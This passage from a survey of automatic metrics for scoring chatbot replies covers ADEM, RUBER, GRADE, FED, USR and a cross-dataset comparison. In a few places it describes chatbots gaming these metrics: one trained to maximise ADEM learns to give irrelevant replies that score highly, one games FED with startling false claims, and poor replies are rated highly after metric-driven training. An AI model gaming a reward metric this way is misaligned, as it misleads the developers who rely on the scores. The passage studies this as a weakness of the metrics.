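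### Learning from human ratings, and checking fluency

BERTScore's matching rule is fixed, so it can't learn which differences matter most to people. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained BERT to predict human ratings directly. The model processes the reference and the reply together and produces one vector *v* for the pair, from which it calculates a predicted rating:

$$\hat y = Wv + b$$

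Here *W* and *b* are learned numbers (this *b* is unrelated to BERTScore's baseline). Training adjusts them, along with BERT itself, to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

Human ratings are scarce, so before using them, Sellam and colleagues trained BERT on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. To make the pairs, they altered Wikipedia sentences by filling in blanks, translating them into another language and back, and dropping words. BERT learned to predict several things about each pair, including its BLEU score, its BERTScore, and whether one sentence contradicted the other. Learning to recognise contradictions should help with cases such as the missing "not".

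On translations from a 2017 competition, BLEURT's average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.625, compared with 0.580 for BERTScore and 0.324 for BLEU. Its lead over BERTScore was smaller on the 2019 translations (0.338 against 0.320). Sellam and colleagues also trained the metric on poor translations and tested it on good ones. Without the artificial pairs, it soon fell below BERTScore and then below BLEU. With them, it still performed well in all but the most extreme case. Chatbots improve quickly, so a metric trained on ratings of last year's replies may be bad at telling this year's apart. The tests covered translations and short descriptions of data, not conversations. BLEURT also still compares the reply with a reference, so it doesn't solve the one-to-many problem.

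Deep AM-FM adds a separate check on how natural the reply sounds. d'Haro, Banchs and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Evaluation of End-to-End Dialog Systems with Adequacy-Fluency Metrics*, had adapted an older translation metric to conversation, and Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep AM-FM*, rebuilt it with neural networks. The adequacy part averages BERT's token vectors for the reply, compares the result with each reference in the same way, and keeps the highest cosine similarity. The fluency part uses a language model to estimate how probable the reply and the reference are as pieces of text, with an adjustment for length:

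$$FM = \frac{\min(p_r,\ p_g)}{\max(p_r,\ p_g)}$$

Here $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of the reply and the reference. The final score combines adequacy and fluency, for example with a geometric mean. A jumble of the right words would get a low fluency score, and so would a reply that is much more probable than the reference. This may help against bland stock phrases, but it could also lower the scores of replies in plain, clear language. "You should take both" is a natural sentence, so the fluency score is unlikely to catch the reversed advice.

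The test data were replies from 20 chatbots to 2,000 contexts, with eleven references for each context and ratings from ten judges. The neural version agreed with the judges better than the original did, but few developers have eleven references for every context.

### Agreement with people on recent replies

Developers still report embedding scores for new chatbots. In *CRISS*, for example, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) used BERTScore and sentence-level cosine similarity, along with ROUGE and LLM raters, to evaluate an assistant for people who code cancer records. One practical problem is that BERTScore's default English model cuts off text after 510 tokens, so the rest of a long answer doesn't affect the score.

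The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026). The researchers hired professional script writers to write conversations about everyday tasks, such as fixing a printer or planning a trip. Language models then wrote their own versions of the next turn. Five annotators rated how similar each version's content was to that of the writer's turn, from 1 to 5. The researchers called this dataset UPHELD and repeated the exercise on LLM-Arena, where the reference was the reply that most people preferred, and Topical-Chat, which contains conversations between people on set topics. The table shows each metric's correlation with the content ratings.

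| Metric | UPHELD | LLM-Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| LLM raters (four prompts) | 0.23–0.40 | 0.32–0.41 | 0.29–0.57 |

Sentence embeddings did clearly better than the other metrics on UPHELD, but ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, beat both embedding metrics on LLM-Arena. The comparison with LLM raters is less certain because Subasic and colleagues used different correlation coefficients for different kinds of scores. They also describe the LLM raters as reference-free, which would make it much harder for those raters to predict similarity to a reference.

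The content ratings measure how similar a reply is to the reference, not how good it is. Embedding metrics are designed to capture this same similarity. In one example, a user asks how to check whether a printer is set as the default. The reference and the model's reply both give sensible instructions, but the model's are longer and include extra steps. One annotator gave the model's reply only 3 out of 5 for content and marked its style as different, yet judged it a reasonable continuation.

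Subasic and colleagues argue that this matters less for practical tasks, where there are fewer ways to give a good answer. They had GPT-4o write two replies to the same message and then judge whether their content was similar. GPT-4o judged the replies similar for 93% of UPHELD turns and 74% of open-ended questions. However, two replies from the same model are likely to be more alike than replies from two different people, so this test probably understates the variety of good answers.

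Agreement was lower in a study where people rated appropriateness instead of similarity. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), a language model tried to write summaries in each participant's style, and the participant rated and then edited them. BERTScore compared each summary with the participant's edited version, which should be about as good a reference as a metric can get, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.37. A simple count of the character changes between the two versions correlated almost as strongly with the ratings, at −0.32 (negative because more changes meant a worse summary), and its correlation with BERTScore was −0.92. For these lightly edited texts, BERTScore mostly measured how much the person had changed.

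## Models trained to judge whether a reply fits the conversation

Between about 2017 and 2021, the leading metrics for chat were neural networks that used both the reply and the conversation before it, which BLEU and BERTScore don't use. Researchers mainly trained these networks either to predict human ratings or, without any ratings, to tell the reply that really came next in a conversation from a false one. A few metrics instead computed their scores from an existing language model's probabilities.

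### Predicting human ratings

The best-known metric trained on ratings is ADEM, short for "automatic dialogue evaluation model", which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, built for Twitter conversations. It turns the context, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into vectors **c**, **g** and **r**, and combines them:

$$\text{score}(c, r, g) = \frac{\mathbf{c}^T M \mathbf{r} + \mathbf{g}^T N \mathbf{r} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

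*M* and *N* are matrices of learned numbers. The first term is large if the reply's vector, transformed by *M*, points in a similar direction to the context's vector. The second term uses *N* to compare the reply with the reference in the same way. The constants α and β put the scores in the range from 1 to 5 at the start of training. Training then adjusts *M* and *N* to minimise the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ratings, with a small penalty on large values in the matrices.

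The vectors come from a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. Lowe and colleagues had already trained this network to produce the next message in Twitter conversations, so they needed the human ratings only to fit *M* and *N*.

Online workers rated 4,104 replies from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they were. Each of 1,026 contexts had four replies: two that retrieval systems had picked from existing messages, one written by a neural network, and a new one written by a person. The researchers paid for only one rating per reply to cover as many replies as possible on a fixed budget.

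On 616 test replies, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.428 with the human ratings and a Pearson correlation of 0.436. The Spearman correlations on the same replies were 0.051 for BLEU-2 and 0.096 for ROUGE. A version of ADEM that used only the context reached 0.366, and one that used only the reference reached 0.352, so the context was at least as informative as the reference.

ADEM did much worse on replies from a system it hadn't seen in training, which is the situation a developer faces when scoring a new chatbot. Lowe and colleagues trained it on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each source. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.145, and for one of the retrieval systems it was only 0.026. Some of this drop is expected, because replies from a single source probably vary less in quality.

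ADEM's scores also stayed close to the middle of the scale. When a speaker in one conversation asked whether the oysters were worth the wait, the human rater gave the reply "they were!" a 5. ADEM gave it 3.1, less than the 3.4 it gave a vague reply beginning "i'm not sure". Lowe and colleagues attribute the middling scores to the squared error, which penalizes a wrong extreme score so heavily that a score near the middle is usually safer.

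### Replies that should have lost points

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) found a more serious problem. They took Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, altered them in various ways, and had ADEM score each altered reply with the original as the reference. The table shows some of the results.

| Reply that ADEM scored | Average score | How often it beat the original |
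|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM gave good replies an average score of only 2.75, even though they were identical to the reference. It also ranked replies badly, so it would not suit a developer who only needed a ranking. It scored the reversed reply above the original about half the time, as guessing would. Replies that repeated the context got a higher average score (3.03) than the good replies. The stock phrase "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the original reply in 87% of conversations, whatever they were about.

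Sai and colleagues trace part of the problem to ADEM's formula. Once the context and the reference are fixed, the formula reduces to

$$\text{score}(r) = \mathbf{a}^T \mathbf{r} - b$$

where the vector **a** and the number *b* are the same for every reply. The score is therefore linear: a reply whose vector lies halfway between two others gets exactly the average of their scores. Suppose that "Sure, what's on?" and "I have to finish my assignment" are both good answers to an invitation to the cinema. If ADEM gives both a high score, it must also give a high score to anything that happens to lie between them. The formula thus copes badly with the one-to-many problem. The vectors were also bunched together. Across 200,000 Twitter replies, their average cosine similarity to the mean vector was about 0.6, which left little room for the scores to differ.

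The researchers then searched 470,000 Twitter replies for the one that ADEM scored highest in each context. This raised the average ADEM score from 2.75 to 3.93, but human annotators gave the top-scoring replies an average of only 1.9 out of 5. In one case, a speaker says they are getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply hoping it clears up soon, and 3.9 to one offering an autographed item for sale. A chatbot trained to maximise ADEM's score could easily learn to produce replies like the second.

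### Learning from false replies

Ordinary conversations are much easier to collect than ratings, and each contains real replies to real messages. Researchers can create a false reply by taking a real one from a different conversation, a method they call negative sampling.

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, used it to train a metric with two parts. The reference part compares the reply with a reference using word vectors. It works much like vector extrema, but it keeps both the largest and the smallest value in each position. The context part is a neural network that reads the previous message *c* and the reply *r* and outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. For each real reply, the researchers picked a random false reply $r^-$ and trained the network to minimise a margin loss:

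$$J = \max\{0,\ \Delta - s(c, r) + s(c, r^-)\}$$

The loss is zero once the real reply scores higher than the false one by at least the margin Δ. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the real reply scores 0.70. If the false reply scores 0.65, the loss is 0.1 − 0.70 + 0.65 = 0.05, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the false reply scores 0.40, the loss is zero and the pair doesn't change the network. The network therefore learns which reply should score higher, but not how high a good reply should score.

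RUBER rescales both parts to the range from 0 to 1 and combines them into a final score, for example by averaging them. Tao and colleagues trained the network on about 1.4 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum, and nine volunteers rated the replies of two chatbots from 0 to 2. For the chatbot that picks existing replies, the Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.32 for the reference part, 0.43 for the context part and 0.49 for the average of the two. The volunteers' correlation with each other averaged 0.50. Taking the higher of the two parts gave a correlation of only 0.36, lower than the context part alone, because a reply could score well by passing only one of the two checks.

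This training method teaches the network to score how plausible a reply is as the next message, not how good it is. A wrong answer that someone posted on the forum counts as a real reply in training, while a correct and helpful answer taken from another conversation counts as false. In the earlier example about painkillers, "You should take both" is a plausible next reply. The network could not learn from the training data that this reply is dangerous, unless people gave the correct advice far more often.

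Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, rebuilt RUBER with BERT. Their metric is usually known as BERT-RUBER. They tried twelve versions of the context part, varying the word vectors, the way of combining them and the loss. The best version used BERT's vectors, kept the largest value in each position, and replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy:

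$$L = -\log s(c, r) - \log\left(1 - s(c, r^-)\right)$$

This loss pushes the scores of real replies towards 1 and those of false replies towards 0. If a real reply scores 0.70 and a false one 0.40, the loss is 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87, so training continues where the margin loss would have stopped it.

Online workers rated 300 replies from one chatbot, with three ratings for each. RUBER's original context network had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with these ratings, and the best BERT version reached 0.55. Part of that gain may be luck, since the researchers chose the best of twelve versions using the same 300 replies. Adding the reference part lowered the correlation to 0.49, whereas Tao and colleagues had found that it raised the correlation. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the different data or language may explain the discrepancy.

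MAUDE uses a wider range of false replies. In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) damaged real replies by shuffling, dropping or repeating words. They also used three kinds of fluent but misplaced replies: real replies from other conversations, chatbot replies written for other contexts, and paraphrases of replies to other messages. Paraphrases of the correct reply served as extra good examples, so that the network wouldn't learn to accept only one wording. The researchers made the paraphrases by translating replies into another language and back, as for BLEURT. To track the order of the conversation, MAUDE uses a small version of BERT to make a vector for each message, and a recurrent network processes these vectors in sequence.

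Sinha and colleagues measured how far MAUDE's score fell when they replaced the correct reply with another one. It fell by only 0.07 for a paraphrase, as it should. It fell by 0.87 for a reply with repeated words and 0.73 for one with shuffled words, but by only 0.29 for a random reply from another conversation. MAUDE was therefore much better at detecting broken sentences than fluent but irrelevant replies. This makes it poorly suited to scoring modern chatbots, which rarely write broken sentences.

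There is little evidence on how well MAUDE's scores match human ratings of single replies. Sinha and colleagues averaged its scores over whole conversations and compared the averages with ratings of those conversations. Across eight qualities, the Spearman correlations had a mean of 0.24 and ranged from −0.04 for avoiding repetition to 0.73 for how inquisitive the speaker was.

### Why random replies are too easy

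A random reply rarely has anything to do with the context, so a network can usually identify one just by checking whether it mentions the same things as the context. If that shortcut works on nearly all the training examples, training does little to make the network learn anything else.

In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested this with misleading replies. Annotators wrote these by using words from the context, or closely related words, in a reply that made no sense there. In one conversation, a speaker says that doing 30 push-ups a minute is "a piece of cake", and the other doubts it. "Watch me do it" is a good reply, and "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" is a misleading one. A network that relies on shared words would score the misleading reply higher. The dataset,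 DailyDialog++, has five good replies for each of about 19,000 contexts, and five misleading ones for each of about 11,000 of them.

The researchers also built a new metric, DEB, by training BERT further on 727 million message-reply pairs from Reddit and an equal number of random false replies. They then trained it on DailyDialog++. The table shows how often each version correctly classified replies as good or false. Guessing would give 50%.

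| Version | Good against random replies | Good against misleading replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| After training on Reddit | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| Then DailyDialog++ with random false replies | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Or with misleading false replies | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| Or with both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

Training on the Reddit data, which added more examples of the same easy kind, improved accuracy by more than eleven percentage points on random replies but by less than two on misleading ones. Adding misleading replies for just 100 contexts raised the share of misleading replies that DEB recognised from 46% to 71%.

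Some of this improvement may come from another shortcut. The misleading replies average 13.8 words and the good ones 10.1, partly because the annotators had different instructions for each. A network trained on both could learn to give longer replies lower scores, or to recognise other habits of the annotators. The same annotators wrote the test replies, so the test wouldn't reveal this. When BERT-RUBER's context network was trained on misleading replies alone, it reached 88% accuracy on them, but its accuracy on random replies fell from 75% to 60%.

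Random sampling also produces some false labels. Annotators who checked 500 random replies confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, so about 5% may have been acceptable. That share would probably have been higher if the researchers had not already excluded short, generic replies, since a reply like "Sure, why not?" fits many conversations.

In a test of DEB, 15 computer science graduates rated how human-like the replies of five chatbots were in 100 contexts. The Spearman correlation with their ratings was 0.52 for DEB, 0.13 for RUBER and 0.01 for BERT-RUBER's network. That network had done well in its own paper, but this test used replies from different chatbots, and the researchers had retrained it on new data. The version of DEB tested was trained with only random false replies, so the result doesn't show whether training with misleading ones brings a metric closer to human ratings.

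### Harder false replies and a graph of topics

In *GRADE*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020) used a search procedure instead of human writers to get two false replies that resembled each real one. For the first, they ran a text search for similar messages and took the result in the middle of the list. For the second, they drew 1,000 random messages and picked one of the five whose vectors were closest to the real reply's. This takes almost no effort, but a reply that closely resembles the real one may also be a good answer. Taking the middle search result probably reduces that risk.

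GRADE also checks whether the topics of the reply follow from those of the context. It does this in five steps:

1. It extracts keywords from the context and the reply.
2. It finds each keyword in ConceptNet, a public database that links everyday concepts, and adds information from neighbouring concepts to the keyword's vector.
3. It connects every context keyword to every reply keyword. The weight of each connection is 1 divided by the number of links between the two words in ConceptNet, so words two links apart get a weight of 1/2 and words five links apart get 1/5.
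4. A neural network passes information along these connections and condenses the graph into one vector.
5. A final network combines this vector with BERT's vector for the context and reply, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

Huang and colleagues trained GRADE with the same loss as RUBER, using a margin of 0.1, and then tested it with parts of the method removed. On replies to everyday conversations, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.281 for the full metric, 0.254 without the graph, and 0.215 with randomly chosen false replies. Choosing harder false replies helped more than twice as much as the graph did. These figures are averages over five training runs, because results varied between runs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the margin loss is partly responsible for this variation, since people give replies absolute scores but the loss only requires the right order.

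GRADE's graph doesn't help when a reply has no keywords, as with many short but sensible answers. GRADE also wrongly gave a high score to a reply that answered an earlier message instead of the latest one, because the reply covered all the right topics.

GRADE's agreement with human judgements varied greatly between datasets. Its average correlation was 0.29 on the kind of conversation it was trained on and 0.58 on another, so a single figure for any of these metrics means little unless the reader knows which data it was tested on.

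### Scores from a language model's probabilities

A language model trained on millions of conversations can estimate how likely any message is to come next. FED, which Mehri and Eskenazi introduced in 2020 along with their 124 rated conversations, uses these estimates without further training. It scores a reply by estimating how the user would respond. For example, if a reply is interesting, the user is more likely to say "Wow! Very interesting" and less likely to say "That's really boring".

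For each quality dimension, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four approving follow-ups $p_i$ and between one and four complaining follow-ups $n_i$. The score is

$$\text{FED}(c, r) = \sum_i D(c + r,\ p_i) - \sum_i D(c + r,\ n_i)$$

where *D* is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the follow-up after the context and reply. The model is DialoGPT, which Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit.

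Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it did at the weekend, and it has two possible replies. The example below uses one follow-up of each kind, with made-up log-probabilities.

| Reply | "Wow! Very interesting" | "That's really boring" | FED score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I helped a friend look for meteorites in the desert." | −9.0 | −12.5 | −9.0 − (−12.5) = 3.5 |
| "Not much." | −11.5 | −10.0 | −11.5 − (−10.0) = −1.5 |

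A score of 3.5 means the approving follow-up is about 33 times as likely as the complaint ($e^{3.5}$ ≈ 33). After "Not much", the complaint is about 4.5 times as likely. One of the two phrases may be more common on Reddit whatever the reply, so zero doesn't necessarily separate interesting replies from boring ones. The scores are only useful for comparing replies on the same dimension. FED's overall score is the average over all the dimensions.

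With the largest version of DialoGPT, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for how interesting a reply was and 0.32 for how engaging it was, but only 0.21 for overall quality, 0.15 for relevance and 0.13 for correctness. Individual annotators' ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the other annotators' ratings, although removing outlying answers probably raised that figure.

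Mehri and Eskenazi explain the differences by noting that Reddit has plenty of both interesting and dull comments, and that users react to them. Users also complain about irrelevant replies, but they hardly ever praise a reply for being relevant. The two researchers warn that a chatbot could game the metric by trying to elicit particular reactions. A startling false claim might well prompt "Wow! Very interesting". Even FED's "correct" dimension doesn't measure truth, because annotators judged whether the chatbot had misunderstood the conversation.

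Later metrics use a model's probabilities more directly, by prompting the model to rate the reply or to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about it.

### Combining several scores

USR, the other metric that Mehri and Eskenazi introduced in 2020, scores each quality dimension separately and then combines the scores. All the scores come from RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, further trained on the type of conversation it has to judge.

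To measure whether a reply is understandable and natural, USR hides one word of the reply at a time and uses the model to estimate the hidden word's probability from the context and the rest of the reply. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. A garbled reply gets a low score because the model gives its words low probabilities. Longer replies also tend to get lower scores, because every extra word adds a negative number.

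For the other dimensions, the researchers trained the model to distinguish real next replies from random ones, as in RUBER. One version takes the conversation and the fact the chatbot was given to work from as context. Its score is used to measure both how well the reply continues the conversation and how interesting it is. The score can reflect interest because a generic reply such as "That's cool" appears among both the real and the random replies, so the model can't classify it and gives it a probability near 0.5. Another version takes only the fact as context and scores whether the reply uses it. This score doesn't measure accuracy, since a reply that misquotes the fact would probably still look closely related to it.

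A regression then combines the separate scores into one overall score. Mehri and Eskenazi fitted its weights to human ratings, so although they describe USR as unsupervised, only the separate scores need no human labels. Developers can change the weights, for example to favour natural replies over interesting ones.

On conversations about set topics, USR's overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with human ratings, compared with 0.34 for METEOR and 0.32 for BERTScore. On PersonaChat, where each speaker plays a character with a short profile, it reached 0.47, but one of its parts, which uses both the conversation and the profile, did slightly better alone (0.48). When people rated how interesting the PersonaChat replies were, the overall score's correlation with their ratings was only 0.02, compared with 0.26 for that part, so the combined score can hide useful information. Mehri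 and Eskenazi caution that USR may favour chatbots that resemble its own retrieval model, and recommend using it to tune a chatbot, not to claim that one chatbot is better than another.

Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, propose USL-H, a metric that groups quality dimensions into a hierarchy of understandability, sensibleness and likability, in that order. The idea is that a reply has to be understandable before it can make sense, and that likability matters little in a reply that makes no sense. Likability is the part that developers adapt to their task, for example by measuring specificity for a chatbot that takes food orders or fluency for one that teaches a language.

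*MDD-Eval* (2021) extended these methods to many types of conversation, using artificially altered data and a form of self-training. *FineD-Eval* (2022) reports that MDD-Eval had the best results at the time on six sets of rated replies. Other metrics from those years, such as DynaEval and DEAM, score whole conversations.

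## How the older metrics compare on the same ten datasets

Researchers usually tested each of the older metrics on a different collection of replies, so the published correlations are hard to compare. In 2021 Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on the same ten sets of human ratings. They used the released version of each metric where they could, but RUBER, BERT-RUBER and a successor called PONE had none, so they trained these themselves on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

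### What the datasets contain

Eight of the ten sets come from papers that introduced a metric, so many of the metrics in the comparison have a "home" set from their own paper. The GRADE ConvAI2 set, for example, holds the ratings that GRADE's developers collected for replies to conversations from ConvAI2. The other two sets come from the Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC), a series of research competitions. For most of the ten sets, researchers trained chatbots on an existing collection of conversations, had them reply to new contexts, and asked people to rate the replies.

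| Set | Conversations | Items rated | Average messages in context | Source of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Topical-Chat | Chats about set topics | 300 | 12.2 | Simple neural networks, people |
| USR PersonaChat | Chats between people playing a character | 240 | 9.3 | Simple neural networks, people |
| GRADE ConvAI2 | An extended version of PersonaChat | 600 | 2.0 | Four stronger systems, including DialoGPT |
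| GRADE DailyDialog | Everyday conversations | 300 | 2.0 | Two stronger systems |
| GRADE EmpatheticDialogues | Conversations about emotional situations | 300 | 2.0 | Two stronger systems |
| HolisticEval DailyDialog | Everyday conversations | 200 | 1.0 | Simple neural networks |
| PredictiveEngage DailyDialog | Everyday conversations | 600 | 1.0 | Simple neural networks, people |
| DSTC6 | Twitter exchanges | 40,000 | 1.6 | Simple neural networks |
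| FED | Live chats | 500 (replies and whole conversations) | 11.8 | Meena, Mitsuku, people |
| DSTC9 | Live chats | 2,200 (whole conversations) | 27.2 | Strong systems, including DialoGPT |

A dataset is harder for a metric when the replies come from stronger chatbots. Weak chatbots make grammatical mistakes and wander off the subject, so even a crude metric can find many of their bad replies. If all the replies come from strong chatbots, the metric has to distinguish better from worse among replies that are all fluent and more or less on topic.

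People rated overall quality in most of the sets, but in HolisticEval's set they rated only how well the reply fitted the context. DSTC9 has no ratings of single replies, which leaves nine sets for turn-level comparisons.

### Agreement on single replies

The table shows turn-level Spearman correlations for nine of the metrics on five of the datasets. The FED set has no reference replies, so METEOR, BERTScore and ADEM can't score it.

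| Metric | USR Topical-Chat | USR PersonaChat | GRADE ConvAI2 | GRADE DailyDialog | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 | – |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | – |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| USL-H | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
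| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| FED | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With 300 replies, the margin of error for a correlation is roughly ±0.1, so USR's lead over METEOR on Topical-Chat could easily be due to chance. The differences between datasets are much too large to be due to chance.

ADEM's correlations are close to zero on almost every dataset. Its best result is 0.12 on DSTC6, which consists of Twitter exchanges like those in its training data.

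Word-overlap metrics did surprisingly well on some sets. METEOR came second only to USR on Topical-Chat. On DSTC6, METEOR had a correlation of 0.32 and ROUGE-L 0.33, compared with 0.12 for GRADE and 0.17 for USR. On GRADE's three sets, however, METEOR's correlations were only 0.18, 0.01 and 0.06. Yeh and colleagues suggest that this is because the chatbots in GRADE's sets are stronger. This is plausible, since overlap is better at catching irrelevant replies than at choosing between sensible ones, but GRADE's sets also have much shorter contexts than the USR sets, which may contribute to the difference.

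Some sets are easier than others for nearly every metric, so the best way to check whether a metric does better on its own set is to compare it with other metrics there. USR came first on its own Topical-Chat set with 0.42, while GRADE reached only 0.22. GRADE came first on the ConvAI2 set with 0.57. The most extreme case is HolisticEval, which averages scores for coherence, fluency and self-consistency. It reached 0.76 on its own set, the highest turn-level figure in the study, and 0.37 on another set of everyday conversations, but never got above about 0.20 on the other seven sets.

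Training on similar conversations probably explains part of this advantage. MAUDE's developers trained it on PersonaChat, and it scored 0.30 on both the PersonaChat and ConvAI2 sets but between −0.07 and 0.08 on Topical-Chat and GRADE's other two sets. But RUBER scored −0.09 on GRADE's DailyDialog set, even though Yeh and colleagues had trained it on DailyDialog.

Three of the sets use DailyDialog conversations, and the same metrics got very different results on them:

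| Metric | GRADE's set | PredictiveEngage's set | HolisticEval's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GRADE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| DEB | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| USL-H | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

For everyday conversations, USR seems useless in the first column and very good in the other two. The most likely reason is that the datasets contain different mixes of replies. PredictiveEngage's set combines replies from a simple network with replies from people, so a metric can do well just by telling the two apart. HolisticEval's set also uses simple networks, and its raters judged how well replies fit the context, which is close to what USR, GRADE and DEB were trained to recognise. GRADE's set contains replies from two stronger systems, and the differences between them are probably smaller. A developer therefore can't choose a metric just by looking up its correlation on the right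 type of conversation.

USR and GRADE agreed with human judgements more closely when a chatbot picked its replies from existing messages than when it wrote them. Yeh and colleagues found that USR's correlation was 0.42 for picked replies and 0.15 for written ones, and GRADE's was 0.43 and 0.31. This fits how the metrics were trained, since their examples of bad replies were mostly real messages from the wrong conversation, which is also what a retrieval system returns when it makes a mistake. Modern chatbots write their replies, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

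All the metrics did badly on the FED set, which has long contexts and includes Meena, one of the strongest chatbots of its time. DynaEval did best, at 0.32, followed by USL-H and DEB at 0.19. Long contexts alone don't explain DynaEval's lead, because it scored −0.02 on Topical-Chat, where the contexts are just as long. The FED metric reached only 0.10 on its own set, less than half the 0.21 that its developers had reported for overall quality.

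### Perfect correlations from two chatbots

The study also reports system-level correlations, some of which are exactly 1 or −1. GRADE's DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues sets each have only two chatbots, and two points always lie on a straight line. The correlation is 1 if the metric gives the higher average score to the chatbot that people preferred and −1 if it doesn't, so a metric that scored replies at random would get a correlation of 1 about half the time.

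On the DailyDialog set, nine metrics, including ADEM, got 1, and thirteen, including GRADE, got −1. Yet GRADE was clearly better than ADEM at scoring single replies.

Four or five systems are not much better. The Topical-Chat set has five replies to each of 60 contexts, and four of the five come from one model with different settings for choosing words. BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEURT each had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.90 on this set, so each metric's ranking differed from the human ranking only by a swap of one neighbouring pair. Their turn-level correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.39.

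DSTC6 has 20 chatbots, so its system-level correlations are more informative, and they differ from the turn-level ones. METEOR's correlation was 0.32 for single replies and 0.08 for chatbots, while GRADE's was 0.12 and 0.61. A developer who wants to rank chatbots may therefore need a different metric from one who wants to filter out bad replies. The choice of coefficient also matters. BERT-RUBER's system-level correlation was 0.83 by Pearson and 0.09 by Spearman, probably because a few chatbots had extreme scores.

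### Combining the metrics

Since the metrics fail on different sets, Yeh and colleagues also tried combining them. The combination of all the metrics beat the best single metric on only two of six sets, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.42 to 0.47 on Topical-Chat and from 0.52 to 0.53 on PersonaChat. On GRADE's DailyDialog set, it reached only 0.15, compared with 0.36 for DEB alone.

This comparison somewhat understates the combination's usefulness, because a developer with a new chatbot doesn't know in advance which metric will be best. Averaged over the six sets, the full combination had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for DEB, the best single metric on average. A combination of just USR, GRADE, USL-H and DEB averaged 0.38. Combining metrics mainly reduces the chance of a very bad result, and four metrics are nearly enough for that.

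### Why the metrics generalised poorly

The NSF workshop met in July 2021, soon after this comparison appeared, and much of its report discusses why metrics do worse on new data. Mehri and colleagues think that researchers often over-optimise for their test data without meaning to. A team that designs a metric while looking at one set of ratings may choose features that suit those ratings and keep changes that raise the metric's correlation with them. In the tenth DSTC competition, nine teams submitted metrics, which also did worse on the test data than on the development data.

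Mehri and colleagues also blame narrow training data. Metrics tend to work well only on the kinds of conversation they were trained on, while chatbots keep gaining new abilities, such as using facts or showing empathy. The researchers recommend training metrics on many kinds of conversation, as MDD-Eval's developers did with about two million machine-labelled examples.

A more basic problem is that "overall quality" has no fixed meaning. A restaurant booking assistant has to be accurate but needn't be entertaining, while the reverse is closer to true for a casual chatbot. A metric trained to predict overall ratings from one dataset also learns how those raters weighted different qualities, and those weights may be wrong elsewhere. Mehri and colleagues prefer separate scores with adjustable weights, as in USR, partly because they expect people to agree more on what "relevant" means than on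 what makes a reply good overall.

All of this helps explain why metrics do better on their home data. It explains less well why USR's correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.65 on everyday conversations, none of which were its home data. The workshop's advice that test sets should cover many chatbots, as well as many types of conversation, is more useful for explaining that range.

Weak generalisation becomes a bigger problem when developers train a chatbot to maximise a metric. Mehri and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Deriu and colleagues in which this kind of training produced poor replies that the metric rated highly.

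### What remains in use

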